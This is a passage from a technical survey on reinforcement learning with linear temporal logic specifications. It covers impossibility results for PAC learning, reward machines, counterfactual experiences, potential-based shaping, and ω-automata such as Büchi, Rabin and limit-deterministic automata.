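Mixing the two actions does not make up for the missing information. Every run eventually leaves *g*, and the action that takes it out leads to *h* in exactly one of the two environments, so any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. A policy that tosses a fair coin scores 0.5 in both, and no policy scores more than 0.5 in both. If ε is less than ½, no policy is within ε of optimal in both environments.

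A learner that has seen no exit must therefore fail at least half the time in one of the environments. Its overall chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, and keeping this at or below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 1,609 samples if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. The number needed is finite for any particular p but grows without limit as p shrinks, so no single number is enough for every p. The learner can't infer how many samples it needs from the size of the environment, which has three states and two actions whatever p is.

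The bound also holds for a learner with a generative model, which is a simulator that lets it try any action from any state. Each sample from *g* still reveals an exit only with probability p, so better exploration does not help.

The same pair gives the same lower bound for "never reach *q*", or G ¬*q*. Every run ends up in *h* or *q* with probability 1, so avoiding *q* forever amounts to reaching *h*, and each policy has the same value for both formulas.

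*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes a version closer to practical safety problems. The agent has to remain in a safe state, where one action always keeps it there and the other takes it out with a tiny probability. Repeated forever, the first action keeps the agent safe with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. But the agent may try each action a million times without leaving the state, and so have no evidence that they differ. With a discounted objective, choosing the second action would hardly matter, because an accident that far in the future barely lowers the discounted value.

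### From one formula to all of them

To extend the proof, Yang and colleagues look for runs they call uncommittable, in which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. One example for F G *up* is a run in which the pendulum is up at every step. The run satisfies the formula, but after any number of upright steps the pendulum could still fall and stay down, which would violate it.

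In general, an uncommittable satisfying run begins with a finite sequence w_a and then repeats a sequence w_b forever. After any number of repetitions, it could instead continue with a sequence w_c and then repeat w_d forever, which would make the formula false. There are also uncommittable violating runs, which at any point could still continue in a way that makes the formula true. An example for F *goal* is a run that never reaches the goal.

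An uncommittable satisfying run gives the labels for a larger version of the two environments. The starting region repeats w_b, the region replacing *h* continues repeating w_b forever, and the region replacing *q* has w_c and then repeats w_d forever. For F G *up*, each region needs only one state, and only *g* and *h* have the label *up*. With probability 1, a run then satisfies the formula if and only if it reaches *h*. An algorithm that could learn F G *up* could therefore also learn F *h*, which is impossible.

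The last step is to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable run. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton for infinite runs, whose cycles are either accepting or rejecting. If no path led from a reachable accepting cycle to a rejecting one, a run that entered an accepting cycle could never fail. Success would then be certain after finitely many steps, and the formula would belong to the guarantee class. The automaton for a formula outside that class must therefore have a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. The accepting cycle, the path and the rejecting cycle provide w_b, w_c and w_d, respectively. The same argument with accepting and rejecting swapped covers formulas outside the safety class, and every non-finitary formula is outside at least one of the two classes.

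In 2021 Alur, Bansal, Bastani and Jothimurugan independently proved that no PAC algorithm works for the whole class of safety specifications. Their proof gives one specification for which no PAC algorithm exists. The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each infinite-horizon formula separately, so none is an exception.

### What happens to existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). One task was F *h* in the first of the two small environments, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 10 to 100,000 samples. The other was F *goal* on a grid with trap cells, where each attempted move from an ordinary cell failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. They counted training as successful if the learned policy came within 0.1 of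 the optimum.

For each value of p, the share of successful training attempts rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. Smaller values of p moved the curve to the right, so an algorithm needed more samples to succeed 90 percent of the time. The paper calls the growth in required samples exponential. But p shrank by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so even growth proportional to 1/p, as in the lower bound, would look exponential across these settings.

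The impossibility rests on the proof, since experiments like these can't establish it. The experiments do show that the difficulty appears at moderate probabilities, well before p reaches one in a billion, and that the algorithms often work. But someone who runs one of the algorithms doesn't know which curve applies, so they can't tell whether 100,000 samples were enough.

### The infinite horizon, not the logic

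Average reward has the same weakness. In the earlier example with the states *home* and *away*, it made the same jump as the formula G ¬*away*. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a similar task, in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other makes it leave for good with probability p. The learner can't tell the two actions apart until it sees the agent leave, whether the task is written as a formula or as an average reward.

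*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that an objective, whether a formula or a reward, is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. This means that for every ε > 0 there is a number H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps differ in value by less than ε. Discounted returns meet this condition. A true-or-false formula meets it only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always decides whether it is true, because its values on any two runs are either equal or differ by 1. Average reward does not meet the condition because it does not depend on the first H steps, however large H is.

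A designer who wants a guarantee must therefore shorten the horizon, assume something about the environment or accept a weaker promise.

### Setting a deadline

A deadline makes a formula finitary and restores the PAC guarantee, but it can also change which policy is best. Suppose the policy Wait has a 0.01 chance of success per step, and Gamble has a single 0.5 chance. Without a deadline, Wait is better. With a deadline of 50 steps, Wait's success probability is only about 0.39, so Gamble is better. With a deadline of 100 steps, it is about 0.63, so Wait is better again. The designer has to choose a deadline without knowing the probabilities that determine which policy it favors.

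Alur and colleagues point out that on runs of fixed length, G F p and F G p both mean that p holds at the last step, so the distinction between them disappears. If p means that the pendulum is at the top, one that happens to swing through the top at the last step would satisfy both formulas.

### Assuming a smallest probability

The problem in the two environments above is that p can be arbitrarily small. A designer can rule this out if they know that no nonzero transition probability is below some positive value p_min. If an action can lead out of a region, the chance that n trials of the action all stay inside it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.001, this chance is below 1 percent after 4,603 trials.

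The learner can use such tests to find out which transitions are possible. It can then identify the regions in the product of environment and automaton where an agent can remain forever and satisfy the formula with probability 1. The remaining task is to reach one of these regions with the highest possible probability. Methods by Brázdil and others (2014) and by Ashok and others (2019) rely on a known p_min in this way, while one by Voloshin and others (2022) also needs a generative model.

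Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the same assumption to bound regret, the total shortfall during learning. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and vₖ that of the policy used in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

Besides p_min, their method requires a finite environment with a fixed starting state and the ability to reset to it. It first learns which transitions are possible. In each episode, it acts on the most favourable probabilities consistent with its data and ends the attempt at a deadline that it recomputes each time. With high probability, the regret grows roughly in proportion to √K, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. This is the first such result for general LTL formulas. The user can end training once the bound on the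 average shortfall is small enough.

But a low average does not rule out occasional bad policies. The method may even return to them infinitely often, as long as they become rare enough.

### Assuming that runs settle down quickly

Perez and colleagues argue that the number of states and actions does not fully capture how hard an environment is to learn, so they add a measure called the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a group twice. For the whole environment, T is the largest value over all such deterministic policies. In the two small environments, T grows as p shrinks, so an upper limit on T excludes the hard cases, where p is very small.

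The algorithm receives T as an input and needs no advance knowledge of the possible transitions. It treats every insufficiently tested action as if it led straight to success, which draws the agent towards whatever it has not yet explored. Once it has tested every action that its current policy might use within T steps, it stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within 6ε of the optimum. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of steps spent with a poor policy is

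|S|³ |A| T³ / ε⁴

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the product.

These guarantees require many samples. On a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap, the product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million samples for each state-action pair. The program took about 40 minutes, and the policy was optimal in every observed run. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, far fewer samples were typically enough, so the theoretical requirement is probably much higher than necessary.

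If T is unknown, p_min gives an upper bound on it, but the bound contains p_min raised to the power |S|. For 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps. The episode lengths in the regret bound of Majumdar and colleagues depend on the same power. Knowing p_min therefore makes learning with guarantees possible, but not necessarily practical.

For tasks of the form "eventually reach the target", *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) instead assumes a bound on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. If the average is L, at most a fraction ε of the successful runs take longer than L/ε steps, so cutting off all runs at that point lowers the probability of success by at most ε. This turns the endless task into one with a finite horizon,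 which algorithms can learn.

The most recent result extends this idea to games in which one player tries to reach the target and the other tries to prevent it. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, assume a bound L on a version of the distance adapted to games, and use a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε steps. For L = 50 and ε = 0.05, this is 2,040 steps. Each player runs a separate learning algorithm and sees only the states in which it is that player's turn. The players must still cooperate during training, because an opponent that deliberately hid parts of the game would make learning impossible.

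The oldest result in this line, *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014), gave a method whose sample bound depends on "a finite time horizon". Later papers describe the method's assumptions differently. Yang and colleagues describe the horizon as the time until the environment reaches a steady state, Perez and colleagues say that the method requires knowledge of the possible transitions, and Majumdar and colleagues classify it as a method for finite-horizon formulas. On each reading, the method relies on an assumption that the impossibility theorem excludes, so the two results do not contradict each other.

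### Promising less

An algorithm can also report the uncertainty in its result instead of promising a fixed accuracy. The method of Ashok and others returns a policy together with lower and upper bounds on the best achievable probability. The lower bound treats all the probability not yet accounted for as failure, and the upper bound treats it as success. The user chooses the time budget and receives whatever interval results. In the worst case the interval runs from 0 to 1 and is uninformative.

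The weakest guarantee is that learning succeeds in the limit. One earlier method achieves this through average rewards. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, instead guess the unknown p_min and keep lowering the guess. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and gathers enough data to learn a policy that is within 1/2ᵏ of optimal, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess is correct and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm learns is optimal.

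Without information about the environment, no one can tell when that stage has come. The proven lower bound on the gap between policies is also extremely small, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for three states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. The tolerance does not fall that low until stage 58.

On nine standard benchmarks, the algorithm did much better than this. Its policy settled at the optimum at a median of stage 2. In the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the bounds on the achievable probability began to converge only around stage 16, long after the policy had become optimal. The bounds are reliable only once the guess for p_min is low enough, and no one can confirm this from the data alone.

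Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers existing LTL methods with optimality guarantees impractical because they need too many samples and because users don't know how to set the parameters on which the guarantees depend. The impossibility theorem partly explains the second problem, since no fixed amount of experience is enough to find the right setting in every environment when that setting depends on the transition probabilities.

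## Rewards from formulas about finite runs

A deadline makes an endless task learnable with guarantees. Most training already has a deadline, because a simulated episode stops after some number of steps. Designers can then use LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but whose formulas are true or false of finite runs. Software can translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton and use the automaton to compute the reward.

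*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines the temporal operators on a run with positions 0 to n. F φ requires φ at some position up to and including n, and G φ at every such position. X φ requires a next position at which φ holds. X φ is therefore false at position n for every φ, and the formula ¬X *true* marks the end of the run.

### From the formula to an automaton

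Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use the example

¬a U (a ∧ F b)

For the warehouse robot, let a be *shelf* and b be *dock*. The robot must reach the shelf, and must be at the dock at that moment or later. It may also visit the dock before the shelf, but that visit does not count. The formula is true of the same runs as F(*shelf* ∧ F *dock*), which has the same form as the formula for the earlier errand of visiting a place and returning to the start.

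A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads the labels of a run one at a time. For each state and label it has exactly one next state, and it accepts the run if it ends in an accepting state. To find the states for this formula, one can work out what the rest of the run still has to achieve after each label. Both operators split into a part about now and a part about the next position:

F *dock* = *dock* ∨ X F *dock*

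¬*shelf* U ψ = ψ ∨ (¬*shelf* ∧ X(¬*shelf* U ψ))

where ψ is *shelf* ∧ F *dock*. If the label does not contain *shelf*, the whole formula remains to be satisfied from the next position. If it contains *shelf* but not *dock*, only F *dock* remains, and if it contains both, nothing remains. These three possible remainders are the three states of the automaton.

| State | What remains | Label | Next state | Reward |
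|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | the whole formula | no *shelf* | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (start) | the whole formula | *shelf*, no *dock* | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (start) | the whole formula | *shelf* and *dock* | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | F *dock* | no *dock* | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | F *dock* | *dock* | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (accepting) | nothing | any | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot passes the dock, crosses open floor, reaches the shelf, crosses the floor again and returns to the dock. The automaton goes through the states 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only the last step earns the reward.

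The last row of the table reflects a choice about how often to give the reward. The monitor of Adalat and Belardinelli outputs 1 at every step in the accepting state. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) likewise gives a reward whenever the run so far satisfies the formula. This choice makes no difference if the episode ends on acceptance, but it makes a large difference for G ¬*hazard*, because every safe beginning of a run satisfies that formula. A robot that has an accident on the last of 100 steps still receives 99 points if the reward comes at every step, but nothing if there is a single reward at the end.

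### The product with the environment

The robot's position does not determine this reward. Entering the dock earns 1 if the robot has already been to the shelf and 0 if it has not. The remedy is to let the agent's state be a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q the state of the automaton. If δ(q, ℓ) is the state that the automaton enters from q on reading label ℓ, the pairs form a new MDP with the transition probabilities

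T′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

The pairs of environment state and automaton state q are the states of the product MDP. The environment still moves at random, and the automaton updates deterministically. The reward now depends only on the latest transition between pairs, so it is Markov, and standard algorithms such as Q-learning apply. The best policy can also depend on the current pair alone. In a corridor between shelf and dock, it heads for the shelf when q is 0 and for the dock when q is 1.

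This works only if the agent can observe q. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) criticise an earlier system, RMLGym, for hiding the monitor's state. The same action in the same place could then earn different rewards for reasons the agent could not observe.

If the agent receives a single reward without discounting, the return is 1 when the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula. With discounting, the agent may prefer a quick but unreliable policy, as in the Gamble and Wait example.

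### How large the automaton can get

The general translation has two steps. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali describe each step as exponential in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same label. The second makes it deterministic by tracking the set of states the first automaton could be in. An automaton with N states has 2ᴺ such sets. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) therefore gives the final automaton's size as doubly exponential in the size of the formula. For example, 2⁵ is 32, and 2³² is about 4.3 billion.

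Many useful formulas stay far below the worst case. Camacho and colleagues give the example of a Minecraft-like game in which the agent makes a bridge by collecting wood and iron in either order and then using a factory:

F(*wood* ∧ F *factory*) ∧ F(*iron* ∧ F *factory*)

Each half has the three-state automaton above, so running both side by side gives nine pairs. But several pairs have the same remainder. For example, an agent that has wood but no iron needs iron and then the factory, whether or not it has used the factory before. Merging such pairs leaves five states: nothing collected, wood only, iron only, both, and bridge made.

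Formulas about the past avoid one of the two exponentials. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) explains that an automaton for a past formula only has to track which of the formula's subformulas are true of the run so far, so n subformulas require at most 2ⁿ states. This improves on the bound from Camacho and colleagues, which was doubly exponential for past formulas too.

### From planning to reward machines

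The idea of rewarding behaviour through temporal logic also started with past formulas. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) considers a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. The paper is about planning, where the transition probabilities are known. Standard planning methods need Markov rewards, but this reward depends on the history. The paper's solution is to attach a number to each past formula and give that number as a reward whenever the formula is true of the history. Separate numbers for a response within one, two and three steps add up, so a faster response receives more reward.

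The algorithm then adds just enough history to each state to evaluate the formulas. For example, "once *request*" means that a request has occurred at some time. It is true now if there is a request now or if it was true one step earlier, so the algorithm can store one bit for this formula instead of the whole history.

Formulas about the future are riskier for specifying rewards. Thiebaux (2006), in *Reward Normality*, points out that they can make a reward now depend on what happens next, or require rewarding one of two behaviours without determining which. The paper proposes allowing only "reward-normal" formulas, which have neither defect, and an algorithm can check whether a formula is reward-normal. Evaluating an LTLf formula on the run so far also avoids the problem, because the automaton has read only the past when it gives a reward.

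In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argue that a programmer has to write the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. They define a reward machine so that each state gives a Markov reward function for the next transition. A machine with a single state is therefore an ordinary Markov reward function. In a simple reward machine, each machine transition gives a fixed reward. *Do It for HER* (2026) identifies the automaton of an LTLf formula as a simple reward machine whose rewards are only 0 or 1.

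Because reward machines are so close to automata, Camacho and colleagues proposed them as a common format into which many specification languages can be translated, including LTLf, past LTL, regular expressions and parts of the programming language Golog. The designer writes a list of formulas, possibly in different languages, each with its own reward. Software translates every formula into a DFA, runs all the automata side by side, and at each step adds up the rewards of those that accept. A learning algorithm written for reward machines then works for all of these languages. The combined machine can again be very large, since ten formulas whose DFAs have three states each can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, states. Reward machines also cannot count without limit, which requires machines with counters.

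### Learning from states the machine is not in

In the product, a naive learner has to discover the way to the dock twice, once with q = 0 and once with q = 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real transition from s to s′, CRM computes, for every non-terminal machine state q, the reward the agent would have received and the state the machine would have entered. It then updates the estimates as if this had happened.

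Suppose the robot steps into the dock before it has visited the shelf. The machine state is q = 0, so the robot earns no reward. But the same step would have completed the task if q had been 1, so CRM also updates the estimate for that step with q = 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, that estimate rises from 0 to 0.5. When the robot later visits the shelf and q becomes 1, it already has a positive estimate for the final step into the dock.

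The extra experiences are accurate because the probability of moving from s to s′ does not depend on the machine state q, and δ gives the next machine state. Q-learning with CRM therefore still converges to an optimal policy. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy did not choose, and at each step it performs one update for every machine state instead of a single update.

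Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. The task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The machine gave a reward of 1,000 per lap, and there was a small penalty for using large forces. All the methods used the same deep learning algorithm, DDPG, and the results are averages over 20 runs. With CRM, the robot completed 9 laps by the end of training. With a hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine, it completed about 6. The hierarchical policies ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while the CRM policy slowed down before turning. Plain DDPG on the product was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

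CRM was unreliable in a second task, where the robot had to pass four intermediate points and received a reward of 1,000 only on reaching a fifth. Some runs did reach the end in 120 steps, but the hierarchical method needed fewer than 90. In the lap task, reaching either point by chance produces a reward in some machine state. In the second task, only the distant last point gives a reward, so CRM has none to pass on until the robot gets there.

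### Sparse rewards

A reward given only on acceptance is sparse, meaning it is zero on nearly every step. Each further stage in a formula makes it sparser. If a randomly exploring robot has a 5 percent chance of finding the shelf in an episode, and then a 5 percent chance of finding the dock, it earns its first reward after about 400 episodes on average. With a third stop just as hard to find, it takes about 8,000. CRM reduces the problem but does not remove it, as the second Half-Cheetah task shows.

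How much sparsity matters depends on the environment. Adalat and Belardinelli compared true-or-false monitors with the hand-written rewards of standard benchmarks, using a separate measure of task completion that the agent never saw. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part arm, average completion over training was 4.84 percent with the true-or-false monitor and 99.07 percent with the hand-written reward. In Frozen Lake, a small grid world, the monitor did slightly better, with 62.16 percent against 58.86 percent. One way to make rewards less sparse is to use monitors with graded output. Another is to keep the true-or-false formula and reward progress through its automaton.

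### Paying for progress

Simply adding a bonus for reaching the shelf is dangerous, since the robot might collect it and never deliver. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and others introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state of the product and adds

γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q)

to the reward for each transition. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

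γᵀΦ(s_T, q_T) − Φ(s₀, q₀)

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀, q₀) is left. The same is true of a run that never ends, since γᵀ shrinks to zero. Every run from the same starting state therefore gains the same amount, whatever the agent does, and the optimal policies do not change.

A common choice makes the potential depend only on the automaton. *RLAF* (2025) bases it on the smallest number of transitions from the current automaton state to acceptance. Taking the negative of this distance for the shelf and dock, which are different places, gives Φ = −2 in state 0, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Camacho and colleagues instead treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any transition it likes. They compute the best return v from each state and set Φ = −v. With γ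 = 0.9, this gives −0.9, −1 and 0. The additions are then:

| Transition | Task reward | Addition with Φ = −distance | Addition with Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 1 (reach the shelf) | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| stay in 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 to 2 (reach the dock) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the robot waits for one step, reaches the shelf, waits again and reaches the dock. With the distance potential, the additions are worth

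0.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 1 = 2

A robot that stays in state 0 forever also gains 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Their returns differ only by the task reward, worth 0.729. But the first robot receives 1.1 as soon as it reaches the shelf, so it gets useful feedback long before it finds the dock.

The potential −v gives the agent weaker guidance. Toro Icarte and colleagues see an incentive in the rise from 0.09 to 0.1 per step after the agent completes the first stage. However, the step that completes this stage adds nothing, so completing it looks worse at first than waiting.

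The theorem guarantees that the optimum stays the same, but not that learning becomes faster. Camacho and colleagues ran each method 30 times in each of three environments. Shaping clearly helped in two grid worlds, where the learner kept a table of estimates. It did not help in Water World, where the agent moves continuously among coloured balls and the learner is a neural network. In later tests by Toro Icarte and colleagues, shaping made every method worse when the agent had to learn several Water World tasks at once.

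One weakness is that all terminal states, including failures, must have the same potential. If entering the hazard ends the episode, a robot in state 1 immediately receives an addition of 1 for driving into it, compared with 0.1 for carrying on. The additions still come to the same total in the long run, but a learner may not have discovered this early in training. In *PlatoLTL* (2026), drones trained with this kind of shaping did worse early on than drones trained without it, because they learned to end the episode by crashing into the boundary. In a grid world with a safety requirement in *RECREG* (2026), shaping based on path lengths in the automaton led one algorithm to a suboptimal policy and another to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

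A potential that depends only on the automaton also gives the robot no guidance within a stage. The robot gets 0.2 for every step in state 0, whether it moves towards the shelf or away from it. This may be enough for a task with many short stages. But F *goal* has a single stage, so the shaped reward still gives no information about where the goal is.

### What finite runs lose

Some formulas change meaning when runs are finite. For example, G F p and F G p both mean only that p holds at the last position, because F p and G p are each equivalent to p there.

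Other requirements become impossible. Suppose a robot has to patrol two separate rooms, so that every visit to one is followed by a visit to the other:

F *left* ∧ G(*left* → F *right*) ∧ G(*right* → F *left*) ∧ G(¬*left* ∨ ¬*right*)

De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of this form to show how much the two readings can differ. An endless run can satisfy it by alternating between the rooms, but no finite run can, because after the last visit to either room the formula still requires a visit to the other. A designer can instead reward each completed round, as in the lap task for Half-Cheetah, but the agent then maximizes the number of rounds before the time limit, which is a different objective from patrolling forever.

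LTLf also shares LTL's difficulty in expressing "every second step". De Giacomo and Vardi note that it cannot express that a run has even length, and they propose a richer logic, LDLf, that can express every property a finite automaton can recognise. LDLf still describes only runs that end. Requirements about endless behaviour need automata for infinite runs, although *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) shows that much of their construction can be done with finite automata.

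## Rewards from formulas about endless runs

A finite automaton accepts a run that ends in an accepting state. An endless run has no last state, so researchers use ω-automata, which accept or reject a run according to the states it visits infinitely often. Combining such an automaton with the environment gives a product MDP, just as it does for finite runs. It is harder to choose rewards on this product so that the policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Most proposed reward rules contain a parameter whose correct value depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

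### Büchi, Rabin and limit-deterministic automata

A Büchi automaton accepts a run that visits at least one of its accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for G F *dock*, which requires a robot to keep returning to its dock. The accepting state stands for "at the dock" and the other for "elsewhere".

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise every LTL formula. Suppose one of them recognised F G *up*, the formula for swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there. It would accept the run in which the pendulum is always up, so it would reach an accepting state after some number of upright steps. If the pendulum then falls for one step and stays up afterwards, the run still satisfies the formula, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Repeating this forever produces a run that visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton would accept it, even though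 the pendulum falls infinitely often and the run therefore violates the formula.

Rabin automata have a richer condition, made up of pairs of state sets, one good and one bad. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. F G *up* needs only one pair, with "up" as the good state and "down" as the bad one. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise every omega-regular objective, a class that includes everything LTL can express, but their size can be doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula.

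The third type, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), keeps the simple Büchi condition but allows some nondeterministic transitions. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe one for a formula of the form F G *up*. Its three states can be called "waiting", "committed" and "failed". In "waiting", the automaton can read any label and stay there, or jump to "committed" without reading a label. "Committed" is the accepting state, and the automaton remains there only as long as the pendulum is up. If the pendulum falls, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there permanently.

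In the product MDP, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent. An agent that jumps too early can end up in the "failed" state even though its run satisfies the formula. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) explains why this does no harm with a suitable LDBA. A policy's acceptance probability in the product is never higher than its true probability of satisfying the formula, and some policy that depends only on the current product state achieves the highest possible satisfaction probability. Büchi automata with unrestricted guessing lack this property because the right guess may depend on future events. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) calls suitable Büchi automata "good-for-MDP".

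Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, prefer LDBAs because their simpler acceptance condition makes rewards easier to define, and because the automaton is only exponential in size for formulas in which no U occurs inside a G. For other formulas, it is about as large as a Rabin automaton.

### Where endless runs end up

An end component is a part of the product MDP that the agent can stay in forever. It consists of some states and, for each of them, one or more actions that never lead outside the component. Using only these actions, the agent can get from any state in the component to any other. Once inside, the agent can therefore visit every state of the component infinitely often. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats forever form an end component with probability 1.

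An end component is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the automaton's condition. For a Büchi automaton, this means the component contains an accepting state. For the task G F *dock* ∧ G ¬*hazard*, a corridor that includes the dock and no hazard is an accepting end component, as long as the robot can move along it without slipping out. The highest satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component and then satisfying the condition inside it.

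If the transition probabilities are known, software can find these components and solve the remaining reachability problem exactly. Model-free algorithms such as Q-learning don't build a model of the environment, so the rewards have to lead the agent to the right components.

### Rewarding every good visit

The first proposal for model-free learning, *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014), bases its rewards directly on the Rabin condition. The agent receives a positive reward for each visit to the good set of a Rabin pair, a negative reward for each visit to the bad set, and zero reward elsewhere. It trains once for each pair. An analysis of the resulting policies then shows whether any satisfies the formula with probability 1.

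Their theorem covers only tasks that some policy can satisfy with probability 1. It states that for each of these tasks there are a discount factor γ* and a penalty such that training with a discount factor of at least γ* and a penalty at least that heavy finds a policy that satisfies the task with probability 1. The theorem does not give the values of γ* or the penalty, and the claim turned out to be false.

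Hahn and colleagues give two counterexamples. The first is a grid of four cells with a start, two safe cells and a dangerous cell in the corner opposite the start. The robot must avoid the dangerous cell and eventually stay in one of the safe cells:

(F G *safe1* ∨ F G *safe2*) ∧ G ¬*danger*

The robot can rest, or it can move at random to the neighbouring cell in its row or in its column. Moving once and then resting succeeds with probability 1. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for each safe cell. The first pair rewards the robot only for resting in the first safe cell, so a robot that lands in the second one moves on and risks entering the dangerous cell. If both directions are equally likely, the probability x of reaching the first safe cell from the start satisfies x = ½ + ¼x, because the robot gets there at once with probability ½ and returns to the start through the other safe cell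 with probability ½ × ½. So x is only ⅔. The second pair gives the same result, so choosing either pair in advance does not lead to the policy that always succeeds.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) later handled several pairs at once by adding the index of the pair to the agent's state, which increases the number of states only linearly. Learning again converges to the right strategy only if the discount factor is above an unspecified threshold.

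The other counterexample needs no bad set, and its lesson also applies to Büchi automata. Consider two policies for G F *dock*, with numbers adapted from a similar example by Voloshin and colleagues. Steady is certain to visit the dock every second step. Risky has a 0.9 probability of visiting it at every step and a 0.1 probability of ending up in a dead end before its first visit. If each visit earns 1 and γ = 0.99, Steady has a return of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50, while Risky has a return of 0.9/(1 − γ), or 90. Risky therefore ranks higher, although it is less likely to satisfy the formula. Moving γ closer to 1 does not help, because Steady ranks higher only if γ is below about 0.11, and an agent that discounts so heavily ignores almost everything beyond the next few steps.

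A penalty for the dead end would correct the ranking. But the Rabin construction penalizes only states in a bad set, and this task does not need a bad set.

Hasanbeig and colleagues use an LDBA instead. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes their reward as a fixed positive amount for reaching an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, maximizing the expected reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximizing the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues point out that this reward can still favour the wrong policy if the discount factor has to stay below 1, as happens with Steady and Risky.

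For environments with continuous states, Hasanbeig and colleagues combine the same rewards with neural networks, and the evidence for this version is experimental. Where they could compare their method with existing ones, it needed about a tenth as many iterations. One test case was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game on which DQN, an earlier deep learning system, had failed to score.

### Turning repetition into reachability

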